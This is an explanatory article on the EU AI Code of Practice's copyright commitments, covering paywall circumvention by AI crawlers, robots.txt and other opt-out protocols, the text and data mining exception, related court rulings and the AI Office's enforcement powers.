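# The EU Code of Practice commitment that AI crawlers will not bypass paywalls

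## The copyright rules behind the commitment

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise that their crawlers will not bypass paywalls when collecting material to train AI models. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. The companies also promise that the crawlers will follow robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator specifies which addresses named crawlers may visit.

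Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. It is for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The two promises are based on a 2019 copyright directive and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. How useful they are to a publisher depends largely on how those two laws work together.

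### The exception for text and data mining

A crawler that collects a newspaper article makes a copy of it. Under EU law, authors have the exclusive right to permit or forbid copies of their works, and press publishers have a separate right over online uses of their publications. Anyone else needs prior consent unless the law provides an exception.

The Copyright Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, sets out this definition in its article-by-article edition of the Directive. Mining bare facts needs no permission, because copyright does not protect facts. But preparing a collection of articles for analysis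 can involve copying them, and recital 8, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, confirms that this copying needs the rightsholders' permission if no exception applies.

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* recounts that some scholars wanted to read the reproduction right as covering only uses that exploit a work as a work. That reading would have left text and data mining outside copyright. The EU legislature instead chose an express exception, which can carry conditions, for the sake of legal certainty.

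The Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research, and it gives rightsholders no opt-out. A company training a commercial model for itself does not qualify and must rely on Article 4, which is open to anyone and allows the miner to keep copies for as long as the mining requires.

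Article 4 applies only if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved its use for mining "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content that is publicly available online. Lawyers call this reservation a rights reservation, or opt-out. If either condition fails, the exception does not apply and the miner needs permission.

The conditions are easy to confuse, but two articles from the same newspaper can show the difference. Anyone can read the first article, while the second is behind a paywall, a technical restriction that limits access to people who pay or subscribe.

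Under recital 18 of the Directive, lawful access includes access to works that rightsholders have made available to the public online, so a crawler that fetches the open article has lawful access to it. An AI company may then copy the article for mining without asking, unless the newspaper has attached a valid machine-readable reservation. The reservation applies even though anyone can still open the page for free.

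A crawler that gets round the paywall to copy a subscriber article has not accessed it lawfully, so the mining exception does not apply, whether or not the newspaper reserved its rights. If the AI company buys a subscription instead, its access may be lawful. Recital 14, which was written for the research exception, lists subscriptions as a route to lawful access. The newspaper can still refuse mining, however, and for content that is not open to the public it can put the refusal in the contract.

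All of this assumes that training a model counts as text and data mining. *EU AI Act*, an autumn 2025 note by the law firm Clifford Chance, described that view as widely held. However, commentary on the Code by Slaughter and May, another law firm, cited a European Parliament report arguing that the exception does not cover generative AI training.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not settled the matter. In *Like Company v Google*, now before the Court, a Hungarian operator of news sites is suing over Google's Gemini chatbot. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes it as the first generative AI case to reach the Court. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained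 on the claimant's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless considered the training questions hypothetically. He concluded that training involves reproducing the works used. He then tested the mining exception against the general limits on copyright exceptions and found no reason to read Article 4 differently. Under those limits, an exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. His analysis favours AI companies, subject to the two conditions. But an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and if the judges follow his main recommendation, they will leave the training question open.

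### The AI Act duty and the Code's five measures

Under copyright law alone, a publisher has to discover the copying and sue, but the AI Act adds a regulator. Paragraph 1(c) of *Article 53*, as currently worded in the European Commission's edition, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and comply with rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". As worded, this is a duty to have a policy, which is not quite the same as a duty never to infringe.

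The duty applies to providers of free and open-source models, even though they are exempt from some of the documentation requirements in Article 53. Under *Recital 106* of the AI Act, anyone who places a model on the EU market should comply, regardless of where the copying for training took place. Copyright itself is territorial, however, so a publisher may find it harder to sue a company over copies made in, say, Virginia than the Commission does to request that company's copyright policy.

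Article 53 leaves open what the policy should contain, and the Code's copyright chapter fills that in for companies that choose to sign. The full text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has one overall commitment, to draw up and implement a copyright policy, and five measures under it:

- Measure 1.1: set the policy down in a single document, keep it up to date and make named parts of the company responsible for it.
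- Measure 1.2: copy only lawfully accessible content when crawling the web, without circumventing paywalls, and stay away from sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
- Measure 1.3: identify and comply with machine-readable rights reservations when crawling, including robots.txt, and publish information about the crawlers used.
- Measure 1.4: take technical precautions against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, and prohibit infringing uses of the model (for open-source models, warn users of the prohibition).
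- Measure 1.5: give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically.

Measures 1.2 and 1.3 correspond to the two conditions of the Article 4 exception, which concern lawful access and rights reservations respectively. The key term in Measure 1.2, "effective technological measures", comes from an older directive, 2001/29, and means roughly a technical control that succeeds in restricting acts the rightsholder has not authorised. For the newspaper above, Measure 1.2 concerns the subscriber article, and Measure 1.3 can keep a signatory's crawler from mining the open article.

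Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act names rights reservations but not lawful access or paywalls, which it covers only through its general wording about complying with copyright law. The Code is therefore more specific than the Act in spelling out the paywall commitment, although the underlying condition of lawful access was already in the Copyright Directive.

Both measures apply when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone crawl on its behalf. They do not cover datasets that third parties scraped independently and the signatory later acquired. Slaughter and May report that the third draft of the Code had a separate measure under which signatories would have checked, among other things, whether the crawlers behind such a dataset had respected robots.txt. The final version dropped it. Copyright law still applies to those datasets, and the chapter expressly preserves it, but signatories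 do not specifically promise to investigate them.

Other late changes favored rightsholders. The drafters turned several promises of "best" or "reasonable" efforts into unconditional commitments, including a promise to comply with appropriate reservation protocols other than robots.txt. They also added an obligation to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

### What signing does and does not change

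Signing the Code is voluntary. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the Code as a non-binding document that guides providers on how to meet their obligations. Those obligations apply to all providers, including those that don't sign. The European Commission's 2026 reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, confirms that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, checks compliance with Article 53 whether or not a provider has signed.

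Signing the Code changes how a provider demonstrates compliance. Under Article 53(4), a signatory may rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that would carry a legal presumption of conformity. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows such a standard can write its own copyright policy, but it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have already accepted the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

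None of this determines whether a particular act of copying was lawful. According to the chapter's first recital, "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". The second leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the national courts and ultimately to the Court of Justice. Signatories also accept responsibility for checking that their policies satisfy each member state's version of the rules before they copy anything there.

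A signatory's crawler might obey robots.txt but ignore a refusal in a site's terms and conditions. The company might still satisfy the AI Office that it has followed the Code. But if a national court then held that the refusal was a valid reservation, the exception would not cover the copying, and following the Code would be no defence to the copyright claim.

A company that has not signed the Code has not promised the Commission that it will respect paywalls, but it still needs a copyright policy, and it needs lawful access to rely on Article 4.

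### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies whose signatures cover the copyright chapter. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe and Cohere from Canada. An earlier version of the page listed 28 names. Eight small organisations are no longer listed and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined, but no large developer has left.

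Meta, which makes the Llama models, refused to sign the code in 2025 and is still not on the list of signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese developers of widely used open models, are not on the list either. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission notes that it will therefore have to demonstrate compliance with the copyright and transparency obligations by other means. The paywall commitment thus covers most of the best-known Western developers, but not every company whose crawlers may visit a publisher's site.

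### Enforcement since August 2026

The copyright policy duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little about a breach. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). For models that were already on the market before August 2025, the rules become enforceable in August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

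The Commission acts through the AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its main powers are to request information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct its conduct, and fine the provider (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding information or giving misleading answers, which may matter in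 copyright cases, where the company holds much of the evidence.

Signing the Code can also affect fines, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office had also said that, until August 2026, it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not implemented all of them immediately after signing.

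That period is over, and on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads them as showing that the office expects companies to have signed the Code by now or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. The office may still leave copyright until later. Just before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was likely to begin with priorities such as safety and security.

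## What counts as circumventing a paywall

The stated purpose of Measure 1.2 is to "help ensure" that signatories copy only works they can lawfully access. The measure applies to crawling that compiles data for text and data mining and for training models. That wording describes the collection of training data well, but it is a weaker fit for retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages when a user asks a question.

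Signatories promise that their crawlers will not get round "effective technological measures" that protect works against unauthorised acts. The Code takes the definition of that term from Article 6(3) of Directive 2001/29. In particular, they promise to respect "any technological denial or restriction of access imposed by subscription models or paywalls".

Signatories also promise not to crawl sites that courts or public authorities in the EU and the wider European Economic Area recognise, at the time of crawling, as persistent commercial-scale infringers. An EU website is to carry links to the authorities' lists. The promise matters to newspapers because a crawler can copy a subscriber article from a pirate site without bypassing a paywall. It does not cover pirate sites that no court or authority has recognised as infringers.

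Neither the Code nor the 2001 directive defines "circumvent". Article 6(1) of the directive requires member states to provide legal protection against people who circumvent a technological measure knowingly, or with reasonable grounds to know that they are doing so. The wording of Measure 1.2 does not require knowledge or reasonable grounds for it. A company whose crawler got past a paywall because of a programming error could therefore break its commitment without breaking the national law on circumvention, although the Commission can fine it only for intentional or negligent conduct.

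### How the wording changed

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a narrower commitment on paywalls than the final text. In the version introduced by Peukert and Castets-Renard, who led the working group on copyright, signatories would not circumvent effective technological measures meant to "prevent or restrict access" to protected material, "such as paywalls". The final text replaced "access" with "unauthorised acts".

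A publisher can restrict copying without restricting who may read. Suppose a newspaper lets anyone open an article but uses a technical control to stop bulk downloading. Under the draft, a signatory could have argued that the control did not restrict access, because the page was open to everyone. That argument is harder to make under the final text, because downloading makes copies that the newspaper has not authorised. The new wording may therefore cover copy controls, download limits and blocks on scraping bots as well as paywalls. Alternatively, the change may only bring the wording closer to the definition in Article 6(3), which both versions refer to and which already includes copy controls.

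The passage on paywalls also grew, from "such as paywalls" to the longer phrase about "any" denial or restriction of access. On a strict reading, paywalls are still only an example of effective technological measures, so the Code does not protect a paywall too weak to count as effective. On a broader reading, signatories have agreed to respect every technical paywall. The words "in particular by" tie the example to the main promise and support the strict reading. But "any" adds little if each paywall must first qualify as effective. The Code does not define a paywall in a way that would settle the question.

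The final Code also changes the exclusion of pirate sites. The third draft committed signatories to "reasonable efforts" to avoid "piracy domains", defined as those offering infringing content on a commercial scale and having no substantial legitimate uses. The final version drops the "reasonable efforts" wording and the condition about legitimate uses. A site with substantial lawful content can therefore be excluded if a court or authority has recognised it as a persistent infringer.

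### The definition in Directive 2001/29

Under Article 6(3), a technological measure can be any technology or component whose normal function is to prevent or limit acts that the rightsholder has not authorised. Such a measure is "effective" if rightsholders control the use of a work through an access control or protection process, such as encryption or scrambling, or through a copy control mechanism, and this "achieves the protection objective".

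Whether bypassing a control counts as circumvention depends first on the control's purpose. A paywall exists to sell subscriptions, but it does so by withholding the text, which also prevents copying. Bypassing a limit on page requests that a website uses only to keep its server from overloading is less clearly circumvention, because an AI company could argue that the limit protects the server rather than the articles.

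Only the rightsholder's authorisation counts. For a news article, the rightsholder may be the author, the newspaper that acquired the author's rights, or the newspaper as holder of the press publishers' right. The Court of Justice of the European Union added in *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014) that Article 6 protects a measure only against acts that need the rightsholder's authorisation, which are copying, communication to the public and distribution. Article 6 would not protect a paywall around a table of bare football results, because copyright does not protect such a table.

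*Nintendo* is also the starting point for deciding when a measure is effective. Nintendo put an encrypted code in its game cartridges and a recognition system in its consoles, so that a console would not run a game without the code. PC Box, an Italian retailer, sold equipment that disabled the system. It argued that Nintendo's real aim was to stop customers from using independent software and playing music and films on their consoles. The Court accepted that a measure split between a cartridge and a console could qualify. It told the Italian court to assess proportionality by asking whether the measure was suitable for preventing unauthorised acts, and whether another measure could have given comparable protection with less interference in lawful activities. Cost and practicality were relevant, and the protection did not have to be absolute.

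The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in July 2026 in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting*, which concerned a free online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts. Parts of the manuscripts are in copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but already in the public domain in Belgium and several other countries. The publishers used geo-blocking, which refuses visitors based on the country their internet address indicates. The copyright owner objected that Dutch readers could still reach the site through a virtual private network.

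The judges held that geo-blocking can be effective if it is "state of the art", and they left the Dutch Supreme Court to check whether this system met that standard. The possibility of circumvention could not "in itself and in all circumstances" decide the matter, because any technological measure can fail against someone determined enough. This matters for paywalls because if a control lost its protection whenever somebody got past it, the law against circumvention would protect only controls that nobody had bypassed.

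The website also asked visitors to click a box declaring that they were in a country where the manuscripts were out of copyright. The Court found that this declaration was not an effective measure because it depended entirely on visitors answering honestly.

Both rulings interpret EU law. *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Anne Frank case, explains that they bind the court that asked the question and other national courts that face a similar issue.

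### Whether the mining exception permits circumvention

If the mining exception allows a company to copy an article, a technical control that prevents the copying blocks a lawful act. The company might then claim that it is entitled to remove the control.

Article 7(2) of the 2019 Copyright Directive applies parts of Article 6(4) of the 2001 directive to the text and data mining exceptions. If rightsholders do not voluntarily make an exception usable, member states must take appropriate measures to ensure that rightsholders give its beneficiaries the means to use it, as far as necessary. A company blocked by a technical control can therefore go to the rightsholder and then use whatever procedure the member state provides, but Article 7(2) gives it no right to bypass the control on its own.

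This procedure is open only to someone who already has legal access to the work, so it does not oblige a newspaper to let non-subscribers through its paywall. If the newspaper has validly reserved its rights, the Article 4 exception no longer applies, and the member state has no exception to make usable. The provision matters mainly to a subscriber who faces no reservation but cannot mine the work because of a download limit. Article 7(2) leaves out the part of Article 6(4) that normally exempts on-demand services supplied under a contract, so a subscription website cannot rely on that exemption against such a subscriber.

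### The opinion in *Like Company v Google*

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 applies the idea of circumvention to a chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article at the centre of the case, which Like Company published on balatonkornyeke.hu in July 2023. The article reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user later asked Gemini for a summary, the answer gave the dimensions of a special pool and described public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

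Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it relied only on the press publishers' right, not on copyright in the articles. The publishers' right covers how a publication expresses the news, but anyone is free to repeat the facts. Szpunar therefore had to work out when a chatbot that retrieves an article does more than pass on facts.

He proposed two routes to infringement. The first is unlawful access, where the chatbot reached the article by circumventing effective technical measures, such as a paywall. The second is recognisable reuse, where the answer follows the article's form of expression so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the measures he meant in the first route include those that restrict access to a publication and those that restrict its extraction. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position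 it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) likewise reports that the test covers measures against scraping.

A claim based on access is useful to publishers because it does not depend on the chatbot's answer. If a chatbot bypassed a paywall and then gave a short factual summary in its own words, the publisher would have no claim based on the summary's wording, but it could still have one over the copy the system made to read the article.

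Szpunar also considered that the Article 4 exception generally permits training, but with limits. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he considered that lawful access excludes plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers), and getting round technical protection. These limits are close to Measure 1.2, and they would apply to companies that never signed the Code. However, Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warned that on the hypothetical questions he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" and might refine it in later cases.

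The opinion also has limited value as a precedent on paywalls. Like Company's site had no paywall and earned its money from advertising, so the judges could decide the whole case without addressing circumvention. Szpunar thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe, but his opinion does not bind the Court, which had not given judgment by December 2026.

### Applying the definition to difficult cases

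None of the Court's rulings on Article 6(3) described above concerned a newspaper paywall, so applying them to one takes some inference. This is easiest for a login wall, where the server withholds an article until the visitor enters a username and password. In the Anne Frank case, the Court of Justice of the European Union named subscriptions and password-protected logins as technological measures likely to protect the copyright owner better than geo-blocking. The only reason it did not require them was that they would have kept readers in other countries from free access to works in the public domain. That objection does not apply to a newspaper selling its own current articles, so the status of a login wall around subscriber articles is about as settled as it can be without a direct ruling. The purpose of the login is more open to argument if registration is free and the site uses it mainly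 to collect email addresses.

A subscriber whose contract forbids mining does not circumvent a paywall by using a valid password as intended. But the ban on mining can still be a valid rights reservation, and EU law does not override it. Article 7(1) of the Copyright Directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the exception for scientific research, but not if they conflict with the general exception in Article 4. A company that mined the articles anyway could therefore infringe copyright.

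It is less clear that a signatory in that position would have broken the Code. Measure 1.2 concerns technological measures, the commitment in Measure 1.3 concerns machine-readable reservations, and a clause in an ordinary subscription contract may be neither. The publisher could argue that access for a forbidden purpose is not lawful access, which would at least bring the case within the stated purpose of Measure 1.2. But the Directive treats access and reservation as separate conditions, and it would be odd if every breach of a reservation also made the access unlawful. A technical limit on downloads would strengthen the publisher's case, since getting round it could count as circumvention even by a subscriber.

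Metered paywalls give each reader a number of free articles before asking for payment. While the allowance lasts, the publisher chooses to show the article, so a crawler that collects it in the ordinary way does not circumvent the paywall. Once the allowance runs out, the site refuses access and the wording of Measure 1.2 applies. Whether a particular meter is effective under Article 6(3) remains open. A meter linked to a reader's account works much like a login wall, but one that relies on the visitor's cooperation is closer to the declaration that the Court rejected in the Anne Frank case.

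With an overlay, the server sends the full text and the page covers it with a request to subscribe. An AI company has a good argument that a crawler receiving this text has not circumvented anything, because the publisher has already delivered the article and it is difficult to say that it still controls access. Publishers can reply that the overlay stops ordinary readers and that protection does not have to be absolute under *Nintendo*. But the test in the Anne Frank judgment was whether geo-blocking was state of the art, and a court using the same standard might well ask why the publisher did not keep the text on its server. The publisher's case is stronger under the Code than under the directive, because an overlay is a technological restriction imposed by a paywall, and the broader reading of "any" would cover it. No ruling of the Court settles the question.

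Some publishers let search engines' crawlers read subscriber articles, so that the articles appear in search results, but show human visitors a paywall. This does not make the articles public. In the Anne Frank judgment, the Court explained that a rightsholder who uses effective measures shows an intention to admit only a particular circle of internet users. Letting in one search crawler does not extend that permission to every other crawler. If an AI crawler got in by defeating the site's check on visitors' identity, that would therefore look like a clear case of circumvention, provided that the check was effective.

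The case is harder when a company operates both a search engine and an AI model. According to Schrepel, Szpunar observed that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. If a publisher lets such a bot read subscriber articles for search, the company has not bypassed the paywall. The dispute is then over whether permission to copy for search also covers copying for AI. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly consented to a chatbot's use of them. His view helps publishers by analogy, but he was discussing freely available pages, not subscriber articles opened only for search.

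The change from "access" to "unauthorised acts" could matter most when a site's server refuses requests from AI crawlers but lets any person open the page. An AI company might argue that an article anyone can read is lawfully accessible, whatever software requests it. It could add that under *Nintendo* the directive protects measures only against acts that need authorisation, and that mining an open article needs none unless the publisher has reserved its rights. The publisher could reply that it admitted human readers but refused crawlers, and that Article 7(2) gives a company no right to override a technical refusal.

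Szpunar's opinion favours the publisher on this point, since he included measures against extraction. The block would still have to be proportionate, and one that stopped only AI crawlers would be easier to defend than one that also shut out search engines or researchers whose mining the law permits. The question remains open until the Court rules on it, and the Court may not need to do so to decide Like Company's case.

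When a site relies on robots.txt alone, the server still sends pages to crawlers that ignore the file. The Court has not considered robots.txt under Article 6(3). The closest comparison is again the declaration on the Anne Frank website, which failed because it depended on the visitor's honesty. Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* concludes more generally that warnings and declarations may supplement technological measures but cannot replace them. By that reasoning, a crawler that ignores robots.txt has probably not circumvented an effective technological measure. It may still have ignored a valid rights reservation, which does not have to block anyone to have legal effect.

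## How publishers can refuse mining and which refusals crawlers must follow

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994 as a way for website owners to guide crawlers. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, wrote the current specification, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards, published in 2022 as RFC 9309. A newspaper might put this file at example.com/robots.txt:

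```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler and ClaudeBot is Anthropic's. Each looks for the group of lines under its own name. Every path on the site begins with a slash, so GPTBot's group bars it from fetching anything except robots.txt itself. ClaudeBot may fetch example.com/news/dolphins.html but not example.com/archive/dolphins.html. No group applies to other crawlers, so they may fetch the whole site.

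The newspaper could add a group for `*`, which covers crawlers that the file does not name. Putting `Disallow: /` in that group would require those crawlers, including newly launched ones, to stay off the whole site. ClaudeBot could still crawl everything outside the archive, because a crawler with its own group ignores the `*` group. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so adding `Allow: /archive/free/` to ClaudeBot's group would reopen that folder to it.

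A crawler may fetch anything on a site if the server responds that robots.txt does not exist, but if the server breaks down, the crawler must at first treat the whole site as closed. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to reach them. The refusal does not affect pages they have already collected.

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, even if the same work also appears elsewhere. If a newspaper licenses an article to a news portal, crawlers visiting the portal follow the portal's robots.txt, which the newspaper cannot edit. González Otero points out in *AI and copyright* that the format is no use to small creators whose work circulates by email or file-sharing services, because they have no website to put the file on.

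To refuse a particular crawler, a newspaper must also know its name. The `*` group doesn't require names, but it also blocks search engines unless the newspaper writes a separate group for each one it wants to admit.

RFC 9309 also has no line for the purpose of a visit. Companies partly make up for this by using different names for different uses. For example, a site can disallow Google's name Google-Extended and still appear in Google Search. According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), this refuses both the training of future Gemini models and grounding, a form of retrieval that draws on Google's search index, so a site cannot use it to refuse training alone.

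### What makes a reservation valid

A reservation under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive must be express and must come from the rightsholder. The person who edits a site's robots.txt may not own the rights to every photograph on the site.

It is less clear whether a sentence in a site's terms of use is enough. The phrase "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" suggests that such means are only an example, but under recital 18 they are the only appropriate means for public online content. The recital also lists "terms and conditions of a website or a service" among the machine-readable means, and a publisher whose terms prohibit text and data mining can rely on that wording. An AI company can reply that the terms must still be in a form its crawler can process, since people cannot read the terms of millions of websites.

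The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg addressed this in *Kneschke v LAION*. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a dataset of links to billions of images with their captions. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check whether the caption matched. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs from accessing the site. Kneschke sued, and in 2024 the lower court ruled against him under the exception for scientific research. It also remarked that a reservation in ordinary language might well be machine-readable, given what AI can now understand.

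The appeal court ruled against Kneschke again in December 2025, and it was stricter about the terms of use. It reasoned that because mining is automated, software must be able to find a reservation, interpret it and apply it reliably. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes this as a requirement that reservations be "machine-actionable in practice". LAION had argued that software must be able to classify a restriction correctly without any risk of misinterpretation.

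The ruling helps AI companies defend crawling done in 2021 more than crawling done today, because the court assessed the technology available when LAION made its copy. Language models can now read a website's terms, and the companies that sell those models would struggle to argue that their own crawlers cannot. González Otero objects that a model's interpretation is probabilistic, so nobody could verify compliance. This objection is serious when terms are long or ambiguous, but weaker when a short sentence refuses text and data mining by name.

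Courts in other countries had already reached different conclusions. González Otero reports that a Danish court, in *BoligPortal v ReData*, accepted text in a website's public policy as a valid reservation. A Dutch court, in *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, came closer to the later Hamburg approach by considering whether software could detect and process the reservation in practice. The Hamburg judgment went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice for review. For now, a newspaper is safer with a signal that software can act on than with only a sentence in its terms, though it may as well use both.

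### What signatories promise in Measure 1.3

Much of this argument is unnecessary for robots.txt, because signatories commit under Measure 1.3 of the Code to using crawlers that read and follow instructions written according to RFC 9309. The commitment has no exception for instructions that serve a purpose other than copyright. If the newspaper disallows a folder only to spare its server, a signatory's training crawler must still stay out. The commitment also covers later versions of the protocol if the IETF demonstrates that AI providers and content providers can implement them.

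Signatories must follow other machine-readable protocols only if these are "appropriate" and either have been adopted by an international or European standardisation organisation or meet three conditions. Under the second option, the protocol must be state of the art, which includes being technically implementable. Rightsholders must have adopted it widely, with different cultural sectors taken into account. It must also be generally agreed through inclusive, good-faith discussions at EU level.

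A protocol that is popular among publishers may still not qualify by the second route, because AI companies take part in the discussions and their opposition can keep it from being generally agreed. The word "generally" suggests, however, that a single objector cannot block a protocol. Terms of use written in ordinary prose do not qualify by either route, regardless of how a national court might treat them under Article 4(3).

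Measure 1.3 also makes it easier to learn crawlers' names. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers, the robots.txt features these support and the other steps they take to comply with reservations. They must also offer automatic notification of changes, for example through a web feed. But the Code does not require them to give notice before a new crawler starts running, so it may visit a newspaper's site before the newspaper has added its name to robots.txt.

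The Code's wording on search engines is much weaker. It only encourages signatories that run a search engine, such as Google and Microsoft, to ensure that complying with a reservation does not directly harm the site's indexing in search. A newspaper that lost its place in search results after refusing training could not claim that the company had broken a commitment.

### The attempt to agree a list of protocols

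The Commission started the EU-level discussions with a survey that ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank's completed response, reproduces the questions, which covered seven protocols from a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. The Commission planned to compile a first list from the results and discuss it at two workshops. It would then publish the agreed list, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. The law firm CMS adds that the Commission planned to update the list at least every two years.

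Open Future's answers suggest that fewer than seven of the protocols were realistic choices. Two, ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry, no longer appeared to have maintainers, and a third, TDM.ai, was not in active use. The think tank had no experience with another two, JPEG Trust and Open Rights Data Exchange. That left the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which mainly works at the level of a website, and a protocol for attaching reservations to individual files. Paul Keller, who completed the response, also co-edits the IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

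The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026, and the Commission published a summary report soon afterwards, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. On 2 September, the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* reported that participants had disagreed at the workshop and that the Commission had therefore delayed the second one. The project, which belongs to a technology trade association, complained that the Commission had excluded such associations, leaving AI developers underrepresented. But according to SCL, the Commission was to invite every signatory of the Code by default, which would have given the largest developers their own places.

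Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the problems with opt-outs. Without an agreed list, no protocol can qualify by the second route, and robots.txt remains the only protocol Measure 1.3 names.

AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, thinks signatories would automatically follow the protocols on the Commission's list. But it opposes using the list to narrow their duty to respect every protocol that expresses a reservation. Such a broad duty is hard to reconcile with the conditions in Measure 1.3. Under copyright law, however, a reservation can be valid even if its protocol is not on the list.

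### Reservations on websites and inside files

A publisher using TDMRep can put the line `tdm-reservation: 1` in the web server's response, the page's code or a separate file on the site. A second field, `tdm-policy`, can link to terms on which the publisher might permit mining. This is why W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a presentation from the group that develops TDMRep, describes the signal as meaning "rights reserved" rather than "no". A company that receives it can still ask for a licence.

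The Disruptive Competition Project objects that a narrow set of publishers controls TDMRep and that it is not an official standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), although the W3C hosts the group behind it. It also says that TDMRep's website-level signals duplicate robots.txt, and that crawlers cannot turn the legal terms in policy files into instructions at the scale of the web.

The strongest of these criticisms concerns the policy files. Software can easily read a clause about compensation and still be unable to establish whether a given use satisfies it. But a crawler can obey the reservation without understanding the offer, by leaving the work alone. The charge of redundancy does not account for the 2024 versions, which let publishers put the signal inside EPUB and PDF files so that, unlike robots.txt, it can accompany a book to another website.

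The project also warns of contradictory signals, such as a TDMRep reservation on a site whose robots.txt allows OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. A newspaper might have good reason to send both if it had licensed its articles to OpenAI and refused everyone else. Only GPTBot would then have a conflict to resolve, unless OpenAI had configured it to account for the licence. Developers would need a rule for such cases, but that is a smaller problem than an unworkable protocol.

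Sources disagree on how widely publishers use TDMRep, which matters for the second route in Measure 1.3. The W3C presentation lists major newspapers, academic publishers and e-book distributors as adopters. Open Future observed only limited uptake, mostly among news publishers close to the project, but noted that TDMRep, unlike most other mechanisms, is explicitly linked to Article 4(3).

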